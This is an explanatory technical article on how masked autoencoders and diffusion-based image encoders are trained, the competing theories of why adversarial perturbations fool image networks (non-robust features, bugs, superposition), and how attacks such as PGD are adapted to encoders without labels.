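# Non-robust features and adversarial vulnerability in masked autoencoders and diffusion-based image encoders

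## How masked autoencoders and diffusion models turn images into representations, and what it means to attack them

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a vector or grid of numbers, called its representation or latent, which other systems use in place of the pixels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, none of which is much use alone. A good representation puts two photographs of dogs close together even when almost none of their pixels match, so a small program can use it to sort, outline or search pictures.

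Researchers long trained image networks to predict labels that people had written for each picture. Self-supervised training needs no labels because it makes a task out of the picture itself. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns by removing added noise. As with other image networks, an attacker can often make both kinds fail by changing each pixel by an amount too small to see.

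A decoder does the opposite of an encoder, turning a representation back into pixels. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce their input. A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input and is trained to reproduce the clean original. MAE and diffusion models both belong to this family, but they corrupt the input in different ways.

Researchers usually use a pretrained encoder in one of two ways. A linear probe leaves the encoder frozen and trains a single linear classifier on its representation. Fine-tuning trains both the encoder and a new classifier on labelled examples. The two methods can give very different results. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the same pretrained MAE reached 73.5% accuracy with a linear probe and 84.9% with fine-tuning on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.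 Fine-tuning only the last of its 24 blocks gave 81.0%. MoCo v3, a contrastive encoder (one trained to give two altered copies of a picture similar representations), did better than MAE with a linear probe but worse when one or more blocks were fine-tuned. He and colleagues took this to mean that MAE's features are strong but that a linear classifier cannot make full use of them.

The choice between linear probing and fine-tuning also matters for robustness. With a linear probe, an attacker faces the encoder as pretraining left it, whereas fine-tuning first changes the encoder using labels. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared several pretraining methods on fine-tuned models because they considered the pretrained model hard to evaluate by itself. This is common practice, but their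 results reflect the combined effect of pretraining and 100 epochs (passes through the data) of supervised training.

### How a masked autoencoder learns

The training program cuts the 224-by-224 photograph into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels square. It removes 147 of them, three quarters, at random. It then uses a linear map to turn each of the remaining 49 patches into a vector, and adds a code for the patch's position. The encoder processes only these 49 vectors. It is a vision transformer, a stack of blocks in which each patch's vector draws on the vectors of all the others.

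The decoder's turn comes next. The program fills each of the 147 gaps with the same learned placeholder vector, plus a position code, and passes the full set of 196 to the decoder, a much smaller transformer. For every missing patch the decoder outputs 768 numbers, its guess at the red, green and blue values of 256 pixels. Write f for the encoder, g for the decoder, x_V for the visible patches and M for the set of hidden ones. The loss, up to a constant factor, is then

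L_MAE = (1/|M|) · Σ_(i in M) ‖ g(f(x_V))_i − x_i ‖²

or in words, the squared error between guessed and true pixels, averaged over the hidden patches. The visible patches do not count. He and colleagues had no theoretical reason for leaving them out: including them simply cost about half a point of accuracy.

Masked autoencoders hide most of an image's patches because neighbouring patches resemble each other, and a network that has to restore only a few can do so by extending lines and textures. In the linear-probe tests, masking too little lowered accuracy by up to 19 percentage points. Predicting raw pixels is also a design choice. Related methods such as BEiT instead predict an entry from a fixed vocabulary of patch codes.

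After pretraining, the decoder is discarded and the encoder receives all 196 patches of each image, with no masking. An attacker therefore faces a deterministic function, which always maps the same image to the same representation.

### How a diffusion model learns

Diffusion models damage every pixel a little (or a lot) instead of removing some pixels completely. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, made standard, the noised picture is

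x_t = √(a_t) · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · e

Here x_0 is the clean image, with pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and e is random Gaussian noise of the same shape. The timestep t is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. The coefficient a_t is the product of (1 − β_s) over all steps s up to t, where β_s rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02, so a_t shrinks as t grows. At step 90, a_t is about 0.915, so the formula keeps 96% of the image's contrast and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.29. The picture is grainy but readable. By step 1,000, the multiplier on the image has dropped to about 0.006, leaving almost nothing but noise.

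In each round of training the program draws a picture, a timestep and a sample of noise, computes x_t, and has the network guess the noise. With e_θ for the network, the loss is

L_diffusion = average over x_0, t and e of ‖ e − e_θ(x_t, t) ‖²

Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the image, because the first formula can be solved for x_0 once x_t and e are known. The diffusion loss is therefore a squared-error reconstruction loss, like MAE's, but it covers a thousand noise levels. The network only has to restore fine detail at small t, when nearly everything is still visible, but must supply the composition at large t. Ho and colleagues derived a version of the loss with a separate weight for each timestep, then dropped the weights. This shifted the emphasis away from lightly noised images and made the generated images much better.

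### Two networks that go by the name of diffusion encoder

The phrase "diffusion-based encoder" covers two networks with different jobs and different training. One is the denoiser itself, whose internal activations can serve as an encoding even though it wasn't built for that purpose. In *Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2023) added noise to a picture at a chosen timestep, ran the denoiser once, averaged one layer's activations over all positions and trained a linear probe on the result. The probe reached 95.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and 50.0% on the harder Tiny-ImageNet. These are the best figures from a search over layers and noise levels. On CIFAR-10, the best result came from a low noise level and a layer partway through the second half of the network, which scales the picture back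 up to full size.

These activations, known as denoiser features, have since become a common tool. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) lists methods that use them for classification, segmentation (outlining objects) and depth estimation. The methods differ in how they extract the features. An activation can come from the connection between two layers or from inside an attention layer, and *Why DiT Models Underperform as Representation Learners without Long Skip Connections* (2026) describes a procedure for narrowing down the candidates, since trying them all would take too much compute. Adding noise to the input is also optional. The linear probes in *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) work on clean images, with the timestep input held at a fixed value. Two reported attacks on "diffusion features" may therefore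 target quite different functions, one random and the other deterministic.

The other network is a compressor. Diffusion models that work directly on pixels take a lot of compute (hundreds of GPU days for the strongest models of 2021), so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues put an autoencoder in front of the diffusion model in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). In one common setting, the encoder turns a 256 × 256 × 3 image into a 32 × 32 × 4 grid, which has 48 times fewer numbers. The diffusion model adds and removes noise on that grid, with the same noise-prediction loss as before, and the decoder then turns the denoised grid back into an image. Stable Diffusion works this way, but pixel-space diffusion models have no such autoencoder.

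This latent diffusion encoder is usually a variational autoencoder (VAE), a design introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013). For each number in the latent, a VAE's encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², from which the value is sampled as z = μ + σ · noise. The training loss is the sum of a reconstruction error and a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler or KL term) that grows as these distributions move away from a standard bell curve. Rombach and colleagues wanted faithful reconstructions, so they gave the penalty a weight of only about one millionth. They trained the autoencoder separately, before the diffusion model, so it never had to remove diffusion noise, and findings about denoisers may not apply to it.

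Many systems contain both a compressor and a denoiser. The feature extractor described in *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compresses the image with an autoencoder, adds noise to the latent, and reads the representation from a block of the denoising transformer, so a pixel perturbation must pass through the compressor before it reaches the denoiser. In a newer design, described in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025), a frozen, pretrained vision encoder replaces the VAE and only the decoder needs training. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes a growing line of such work. The robustness of the compressor in such a model is the robustness of the vision encoder it uses.

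### What an attack is

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x, found by optimization, that makes a model fail on x + δ. The budget ε limits the size of δ. Under an l-infinity budget, no single pixel value may change by more than ε, commonly a few brightness steps out of 255, such as 4/255. An l2 budget instead limits the total length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the attacker may concentrate the whole change in a few pixels. The two kinds of budget are hard to compare by eye. For example, changing every value of a 224-by-224 color photograph by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 length of about 6.1. The value of ε also depends on the pixel scale, so 4/255 on a 0 to 1 scale becomes 8/255 on the −1 to 1 scale of a diffusion model.

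Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem as a maximization: among all perturbations within the budget, find the one with the highest loss. Their tool for it was projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name usually climbs. One step is

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L(x_old)) )

The gradient ∇L gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises. The sign function discards the gradient's size, α is the step length, and Π (the projection) moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Suppose the budget is 4 brightness levels and the step is 2. A pixel value that was 120 in the clean picture is at 123 after earlier steps, and its gradient is +0.03. The step takes it to 125, one more than the budget allows, and the projection sets it back to 124. A neighbouring value,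 87 in the clean picture and now 88, has a gradient of −0.0004. It moves to 86, which is within the budget. Before projection, both values moved by the same amount although one gradient was 75 times the size of the other, which is how many small sensitivities add up to a large effect.

Attackers repeat the step, often 10 to 100 times, and often start from a random point within the budget. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single full-size step from the clean picture. For l2 budgets, attackers normally step along the gradient itself and shorten δ when it exceeds the budget. They may aim for a specific outcome (a targeted attack) or for any failure (an untargeted attack).

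PGD is still the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). The support for using it comes from an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out rare, much worse perturbations that PGD misses. PGD can therefore prove that a model is vulnerable, but its failure is only weak evidence of robustness. That evidence is weaker still for denoiser features computed with fresh noise, because the gradient changes with each draw and an attacker who does not average over many draws may be following noise.

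All this assumes a white-box attack, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes as one where the adversary knows the model's structure and weights. In a transfer attack, the adversary lacks this access and makes the perturbation on another model, hoping it also works on the target. This is normally harder. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transfer attacks. The distinction is less clear for pretrained encoders because their weights are often public, as with those Rombach and colleagues released. A company may keep its classifier secret but have built it on an encoder that anyone can download and differentiate. Transfer also provides evidence about why attacks work, since a perturbation that exploits a quirk of one network has no obvious reason to work on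 another.

When PGD attacks a classifier, it increases a loss L that measures the gap between the prediction and the correct label. The label also provides a possible explanation for why the attack works. In learning to predict it, the network may have come to rely on non-robust features, which are faint patterns that go with the label in ordinary pictures but that a small perturbation can reverse. MAEs and diffusion models are trained without labels, so an attacker needs another loss, such as the distance between the clean and perturbed representations. Substituting this loss makes the attack possible but doesn't explain why it works.

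An attacker can exploit a supervised classifier through its labels, but it is less clear what there is to exploit in a model trained only to reconstruct. There are some hints. Ho and colleagues found that most of the information their model needed to encode an image exactly went into imperceptible details, so training a network to restore pixels gives at least some reward for registering very faint patterns. Denoising also teaches a network more than texture. *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images* (2025) reports that images with similar internal activations tend to be similar in meaning. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) show MAE reconstructions that break down after an invisible perturbation. This evidence is inconclusive, because an encoder that merely magnifies small changes of any kind would fail in much the same way.

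## What non-robust features are, and what else could explain adversarial examples

For several years after their discovery, researchers mostly treated adversarial examples as defects caused by overfitting or the odd geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed them instead to non-robust features, arguing that training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor patterns that people can see. Their theory is about supervised classifiers, and whether it extends to encoders trained by reconstruction depends on its exact claims.

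### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a single number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful (for some ρ above zero) if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

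E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It helps on clean images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average. Whether a feature is robust depends on the attack budget, so the same feature can be robust at 1/255 and non-robust at 8/255. The definition does not refer to human vision.

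Suppose an image consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.1·y and variance 1, where the label y is +1 or −1. The sign of any one number matches the label only 54% of the time. The sum of all 1,000 has mean 100·y and a standard deviation of about 31.6, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every number by 0.2 against the label, no single value looks out of place, because the shift is only a fifth of each number's standard deviation. But the mean of the sum moves from 100·y to −100·y, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is now wrong 99.9% of the time.

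Random changes of the same size do almost no harm. If each coordinate moves by 0.2 in a random direction, the moves mostly cancel and the sum typically changes by about 6, compared with 200 for the attack. With a budget of only 0.05 per coordinate, the attacker cannot reverse any feature, and the classifier is still right 94% of the time.

A classifier can rely on such weak evidence even when it has something better. *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022) analyses a version of the example with one extra coordinate that correlates strongly with the label. The best ordinary linear classifier still relies mainly on the weak coordinates, and its accuracy is over 99% on clean inputs but under 0.2% under attack. The idea goes back to *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), which describes the budget as setting a threshold for how strongly a feature must correlate with the label. A robust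 classifier can't use features below that threshold, so it loses some accuracy on clean images.

### Filtering features out of real pictures

The features in real photographs aren't labeled, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to filter them. They first used adversarial training to produce a robust ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) for CIFAR-10. At each step of this training, PGD perturbs the images and the network learns to classify the perturbed versions.

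To build what they called a robust dataset, they paired each training image with a random starting image. They then adjusted the starting image's pixels through 1,000 steps of gradient descent to make the robust network's last hidden layer respond to it much as it did to the training image. They gave the resulting image the training image's label. Anything the robust network ignores should stay roughly as it was in the starting image, which is unrelated to the label, so the features that the robust network uses are the main ones left to learn from. They built the non-robust dataset the same way, but used an ordinarily trained network instead of the robust one. The images in this dataset still look like the starting images, so most of the labels seem wrong to a person.

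The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with and without l2 PGD attacks. An l2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, changes each pixel's red, green and blue values by about 2.3 levels out of 255.

| Training data and method | Clean | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
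| Robust dataset, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust dataset, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset produced a fairly robust network even though the training procedure included no defense against attacks, so the data must account for part of the vulnerability. Different architectures gave the same results, so the altered images were not simply encoding the filter network's weights. However, training on the robust dataset gave only part of the robustness that adversarial training achieves.

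In their other, more startling experiment, they took each training image, used targeted PGD with an l2 budget of 0.5 to make an ordinary network assign it to a wrong class, and recorded that class as its label. They drew the wrong class at random for the random-target set. For the next-class set, they always used the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". A new network trained on the next-class set can therefore learn the label "deer" only from pictures of cats with an invisible perturbation.

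These networks nevertheless learned to classify clean, correctly labelled test images. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, networks trained on the random-target set reached 63.3% accuracy and those trained on the next-class set reached 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes and an l2 budget of 3, they reached 87.9% and 64.4%. The perturbations must have contained something also present in real deer. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports useful non-robust features in medical images too, and notes that they generally look like noise in isolation.

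The random-target set is weaker evidence for the theory than the next-class set, because a network can learn some of its labels from robust features. An attack towards "deer" can also push robust features slightly in the deer direction. The push is too small to make a person see a deer, but a network can still learn from it because random labels make the robust features otherwise uninformative. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features and reached 23.5% accuracy from the random-target set. The same features gave 6.8% from the next-class set, which is worse than guessing, because in that set they point to the image's original class instead of its new label.

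The next-class experiment also makes up for a weakness in the definition of non-robust features. Adding a useful, robust pattern to a useless, fragile one gives a function that counts as useful and non-robust, although its fragile part predicts nothing. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted this but pointed out that the experiment rules out such functions as an explanation. If an attack exploited such a function, it would flip only the useless part, the robust part would stay attached to the wrong label, and the new network would fail on clean images. Researchers therefore have to run the relearning experiment to find out what an attack exploits, because the definition alone cannot settle it.

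The theory could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a next-class set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples were more likely to fool the architectures that had learned more from this set.

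### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

These experiments show that some adversarial examples use predictive patterns, but not that all of them do. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to construct some that don't. He trained a target network f and ten more networks f_1 to f_10, identical except for their random starting weights, and searched for a perturbation that minimizes

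L(f, x + δ, target class) + average over i of L(f_i, x + δ, true class)

where L(f, x, c) is the loss of network f on image x when c is taken as the label. A pattern that really indicates "deer" would push the ten other networks towards "deer" as well, and the averaged term penalizes that. The search therefore favours whatever fools f alone.

At an l-infinity budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled f 98.6% of the time (99.6% for ordinary PGD). On a newly trained network not used in the search, they produced the target class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

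Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment. A network trained on PGD examples reached 23.7% accuracy on clean test images, but one trained on the non-transferable examples reached only 2.5%, far below chance. When a cat was labeled "deer", the non-transferable perturbation contained no deer pattern, so only the visible cat was associated with the label. The network learned this association and gave clean images the next class on the list 75.9% of the time.

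He also described a toy problem in which the data have no fragile pattern to exploit. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. But when a network was trained until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, changing each pixel by at most 0.01 changed its prediction on almost all test images. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The vulnerability here comes from the network distorting its decision boundary to memorize the wrong labels.

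Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that fixing bugs will not be enough as long as useful non-robust features exist, not that all adversarial examples come from features. They also took the result as support, since the examples that didn't transfer were the ones a new network learned nothing from. The reply seems fair, but it leaves open how many of the examples attackers find in practice are bugs.

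### Measuring the share of bugs

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, gave the name adversarial bugs to examples that work without adding or removing predictive features of the data. To detect them, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and averaged the copies' predictions. Writing F for this average, their measure is

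JS_Δ = JS( F(x), F(x_adv) ) / (average JS between clean images of the two classes)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The two classes are the image's original class and the one the attack produced. A value near 1 means that the ensemble's predictions changed about as much as they would between a real cat and a real deer, for example, while a value near 0 means that the attack fooled one network but barely changed the other networks' predictions.

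They tested the idea by applying the random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes used to train the networks. A network trained this way should mostly learn features that survive such alterations. After these alterations, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples at an l-infinity budget of 16/255 kept their target label, compared with 3.9% of non-transferable examples made by Nakkiran's method. Of the non-transferable examples, 85.7% went back to their correct class. They also repeated the relearning experiments, in which the next-class set gave 33.4% accuracy with ordinary PGD examples and 7.8% with non-transferable ones.

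Bugs were common at small budgets. Among successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 51.4% had a JS_Δ below 0.05 at a budget of 1/255. The share fell to 32.3% at 3/255, 10.4% at 5/255 and 0.1% at 8/255. Triggering a quirk of one network apparently takes a smaller perturbation than reversing a real feature, but once the budget allows both, PGD mostly produces perturbations that reverse features.

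The figures for the smallest budgets need some caution because some of these "bugs" may be weak uses of features. An attack at 1/255 succeeds mainly on images that were already close to being misclassified (the network still got 66.5% of images right). A slight change along a real feature may be enough to get such an image misclassified, yet would hardly affect the ensemble. Crawford and colleagues also think the two kinds of adversarial example lie on a continuum.

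Their best evidence for two separate weaknesses comes from training with sharpness-aware minimization, which favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change a little. They tried it because bugs sit in sharp, narrow dips of the loss. It removed many of the bugs, and at 1/255 the share of successful attacks with a JS_Δ below 0.05 dropped from 51.4% to 9.2%. But the data features were as fragile as before, since the average l2 perturbation needed to move them stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

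Crawford and colleagues also re-examined robust datasets. Under attacks of size 8/255, a network trained on their version of the robust dataset kept only 2.0% accuracy, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Most successful attacks on the first network moved data features, which is evidence against bugs as the explanation for the difference. They concluded that robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones, and that ordinary training on the robust dataset learns those non-robust parts again. If so, whether a feature is fragile depends partly on how a network computes it, which changing the dataset alone can't fix.

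### Too many features in too few dimensions

The superposition account starts from how a network stores its features. Many researchers who study the insides of neural networks describe a representation as a sum of directions, one per feature, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. A representation with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. But most features are absent from most images, so a network can fit in many more by letting the directions overlap slightly. This is superposition, and its price is interference. If feature i has strength a_i and a direction v_i of length 1, then measuring the representation along direction v_j gives

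a_j + Σ_(i ≠ j) a_i (v_i · v_j)

The sum is the part that other features contribute by accident. Suppose feature j is absent and its direction overlaps by 0.1 with those of 50 other features. An ordinary picture might contain two of those at full strength. That adds 0.2 to the reading for j, which is small enough for the network to suppress with a threshold. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.2 adds 1.0, as much as if feature j were fully present. Many small pushes add up, as in the 1,000-coordinate example, but here they do so because the network packs its features into overlapping directions.

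*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) is especially relevant to encoders because its main experiment uses small autoencoders and no labels. Each autoencoder compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them, with squared error as the loss. The model packs in more features when they are rarer, so Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how rare the features were. They then perturbed the inputs to make the reconstruction as bad as possible, limiting the perturbation's l2 norm to 10% of the average input norm. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the model arranges its features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

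Their evidence from a full-sized network is more indirect. Nobody can yet count the features in a real image classifier, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a representation into many features of which only a few are active at once. The autoencoders reconstructed the representations of adversarially trained ResNet18s more accurately than those of an ordinary one, as expected if robust networks pack their features less tightly. In the network's last stage, PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many of the recovered features as clean images did. These findings fit the theory but don't show that superposition caused the vulnerability.

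The interference account can also predict the form of an attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) studied small linear classifiers with a narrow middle layer. The best l2 attack on these classifiers is proportional to Wᵀ(w_t − w_s), where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_s and w_t are the directions from which the classifier reads the source and target classes. PGD found almost the same perturbations, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the middle layer was wide enough to give every class its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

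They also found that transfer depends on the data. With uncorrelated inputs, each training run arranged its features differently, and attacks transferred between networks only 5% of the time. Strong correlations forced nearly the same arrangement every time, and transfer rose to 98%.

The effect was weaker in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and checked whether overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect classes other than its source and target. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions before the final classifier, but 0.16 with ten, one for each class. The two-dimensional bottleneck also limited accuracy to only 58.7%. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

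### Where superposition fits with the feature theory

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi tries to combine the two accounts. Elimadi used the same kind of autoencoder but decided in advance which of its 100 inputs were robust, giving 30 a large amplitude (6.0) and the other 70 a small one (0.2). Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at each of the four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 at the two highest levels. On this view, adversarial training reduces interference by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store.

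The setup almost guarantees this result. The attack's budget is a tenth of the average input length, and the large inputs determine nearly all of that length. The budget is roughly 1, several times the largest value that a weak input can take. An attacker can therefore overwhelm any weak input, and a model trained against such attacks gains little by keeping the weak inputs. "Non-robust" here also just means small. The weak inputs don't predict anything except themselves, whereas the features of Ilyas and colleagues predict something else that matters. The experiment does at least show that reconstruction training can retain very faint features without any labels.

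Superposition thus fills a gap in the feature theory, which describes patterns in the data but not how a network stores them. In Gorton and Lewis's view, the new network in the relabelling experiments can learn from adversarial perturbations because they contain interfering combinations of useful features.

Ilyas and colleagues treat robustness as a property of a feature, the data and the perturbation budget, whereas Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that matter for the decision. The 1,000-coordinate example supports the feature theory, because the decision of a network with a separate dimension for every coordinate would be just as easy to reverse. The linear classifiers with no adversarial examples are weaker evidence for the other account than they seem, because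 the correct class in that task is by definition the one with the largest total input, so the data contain no faint, reversible clue. Each mechanism can evidently produce adversarial examples without the other.

In the ensemble measure of Crawford and colleagues, interference would also look like a bug if it differed between training runs, and like a feature if it was caused by the data and appeared in every run. The measure shows whether similar networks share a weakness, but not whether the weakness comes from the data or from how the networks pack their features.

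### What each account predicts for an encoder trained without labels

The definition of a non-robust feature carries over to reconstruction if y is something the model has to restore. In the 1,000-coordinate example, suppose the coordinates are values in the visible patches of a picture and y indicates whether a hidden patch is light or dark. A masked autoencoder that predicts y from their sum will almost always be right, but the same shift of 0.2 will make it fill in a light patch where a dark one belongs. For a diffusion model, y would describe the clean image and the features would come from the noised one. Ilyas and colleagues expected random noise to damage non-robust features disproportionately, so a denoiser should rely on them less as the noise grows.

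A classifier benefits from any pattern that correlates with the label, however faint. Under squared error, a reconstruction model reduces its loss very little by reproducing a faint pattern, but it can reduce its loss a lot by using that pattern to predict large, visible content elsewhere in the image. The feature theory applies most naturally to faint patterns that are predictive in this way.

The most direct test would adapt the next-class experiment. An attacker would perturb the visible patches of one picture until a masked autoencoder fills in the masked patches with content from another picture. A new model would then train on the perturbed patches paired with that other content. It should reconstruct clean pictures better than a model trained on random pairings if the perturbations use real features, but no better if they are bugs. Under superposition, either result is possible, depending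 on whether the data lead both models to pack their features in the same way.

Likewise, adversarial examples should transfer between two encoders that differ only in their random starting weights if they exploit features, but not if they exploit bugs. Transfer between encoders trained with different objectives is harder to predict, because the objectives may reward different patterns. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2023 argument that non-robust features are shortcuts useful only under supervised objectives. If so, the theory would hardly apply to these encoders. High latent amplification (how much an encoder magnifies a small input change) would fit any of the three accounts.

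The accounts also imply different remedies. If superposition causes the vulnerability, a wider representation trained on the same pictures with the same objective should be harder to attack, as long as the model spreads its features out in the extra room rather than storing more of them. If non-robust features in the data are the cause, width alone should make little difference. Smoother training should remove bugs with little or no loss of reconstruction quality, but a model that stops using useful non-robust features should reconstruct clean pictures less well.

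## How to attack an encoder that has no labels

To test these accounts on a self-supervised encoder, an attacker needs an attack objective, a quantity to maximize in place of the classification loss. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, surveyed attacks on supervised models and left unsupervised ones to later work. Researchers have since tried many objectives, but most use PGD or a close variant to maximize them within a fixed budget. The choice of objective determines what the attacker must know and what kind of failure the attack can find.

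| Attack objective | What the attacker needs | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss | Encoder, the task's head, and a label or the model's own prediction | The chosen task, sometimes others |
| Feature distance, untargeted | Encoder | Any task that uses the parts of the representation that moved |
| Feature distance, targeted | Encoder and a second image | Tasks mistake one image for the other |
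| Pretraining loss | Encoder and any parts used only in training | The pretraining task, others only indirectly |
| VAE latent or posterior | VAE encoder | Whatever uses the latent, such as a decoder or diffusion model |
| VAE output | VAE encoder and decoder | Reconstruction |
| Attention | Encoder, including its attention weights | Mostly tasks that depend on where things are |
| Universal feature distance | Encoder and a collection of images | Many images, with one perturbation |

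### Attacking through a task's head

The attack closest to the supervised one puts a head on the encoder. A head is the small network, often just a linear probe, that turns a representation into an answer. With f for the encoder, h for the head and y for the correct answer, the attacker solves

max over δ of L( h(f(x + δ)), y )

where δ stays within the budget. The true label is optional. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, took the class c that the model gives the clean image and minimized

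p(c | x + δ) − max over c′ ≠ c of p(c′ | x + δ)

which is the lead of that class over its nearest rival. The answer changes when the lead drops below zero.

An attacker can use the same method on very different encoders by fitting a linear head to each one and attacking with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this with contrastive, MAE and diffusion encoders in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. But the perturbation only has to move the representation in directions that the head uses, so other tasks may suffer less. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the segmentation head of DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder whose training includes a masked-patch objective. Segmentation collapsed, but a classifier on the same encoder still got 40.6% of the images right.

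### Moving the representation

A feature-distance attack does without the head. The untargeted form pushes the representation away from its original position:

max over δ of ‖ f(x + δ) − f(x) ‖²

The targeted form pulls it toward the representation of another picture, x′:

min over δ of ‖ f(x + δ) − f(x′) ‖²

If a targeted attack gets close enough, every system built on the encoder will treat the first picture as if it were the second.

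With no perturbation, the distance is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and an untargeted PGD attack can't leave its starting point. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors, has the same problem because it is at its maximum there. Attackers therefore start from a small random perturbation. Pulfer and colleagues' published pseudocode starts from the clean image, so anyone using it would need to add a random start.

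Their attack minimizes the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed representations after subtracting μ, the average representation of a set of training images:

min over δ of cos( f(x + δ) − μ, f(x) − μ )

Subtracting the average matters when all representations share a large component. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. On a base-size MAE, subtracting the average lowered accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2%.

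Pulfer and colleagues tested 18 pretrained encoders, including MAEs of three sizes. They ran 50 steps of PGD and set the overall distortion to a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which is a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. All the encoders were vision transformers, which output one vector per patch (a patch token) and usually another for the whole image (the class token). The attack can target either kind of token. The table gives the smallest DINOv2's classification accuracy in percent and its segmentation score, which measures how well the predicted and true regions overlap.

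| Attack | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Feature distance, class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Feature distance, patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Through the classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Through the segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |

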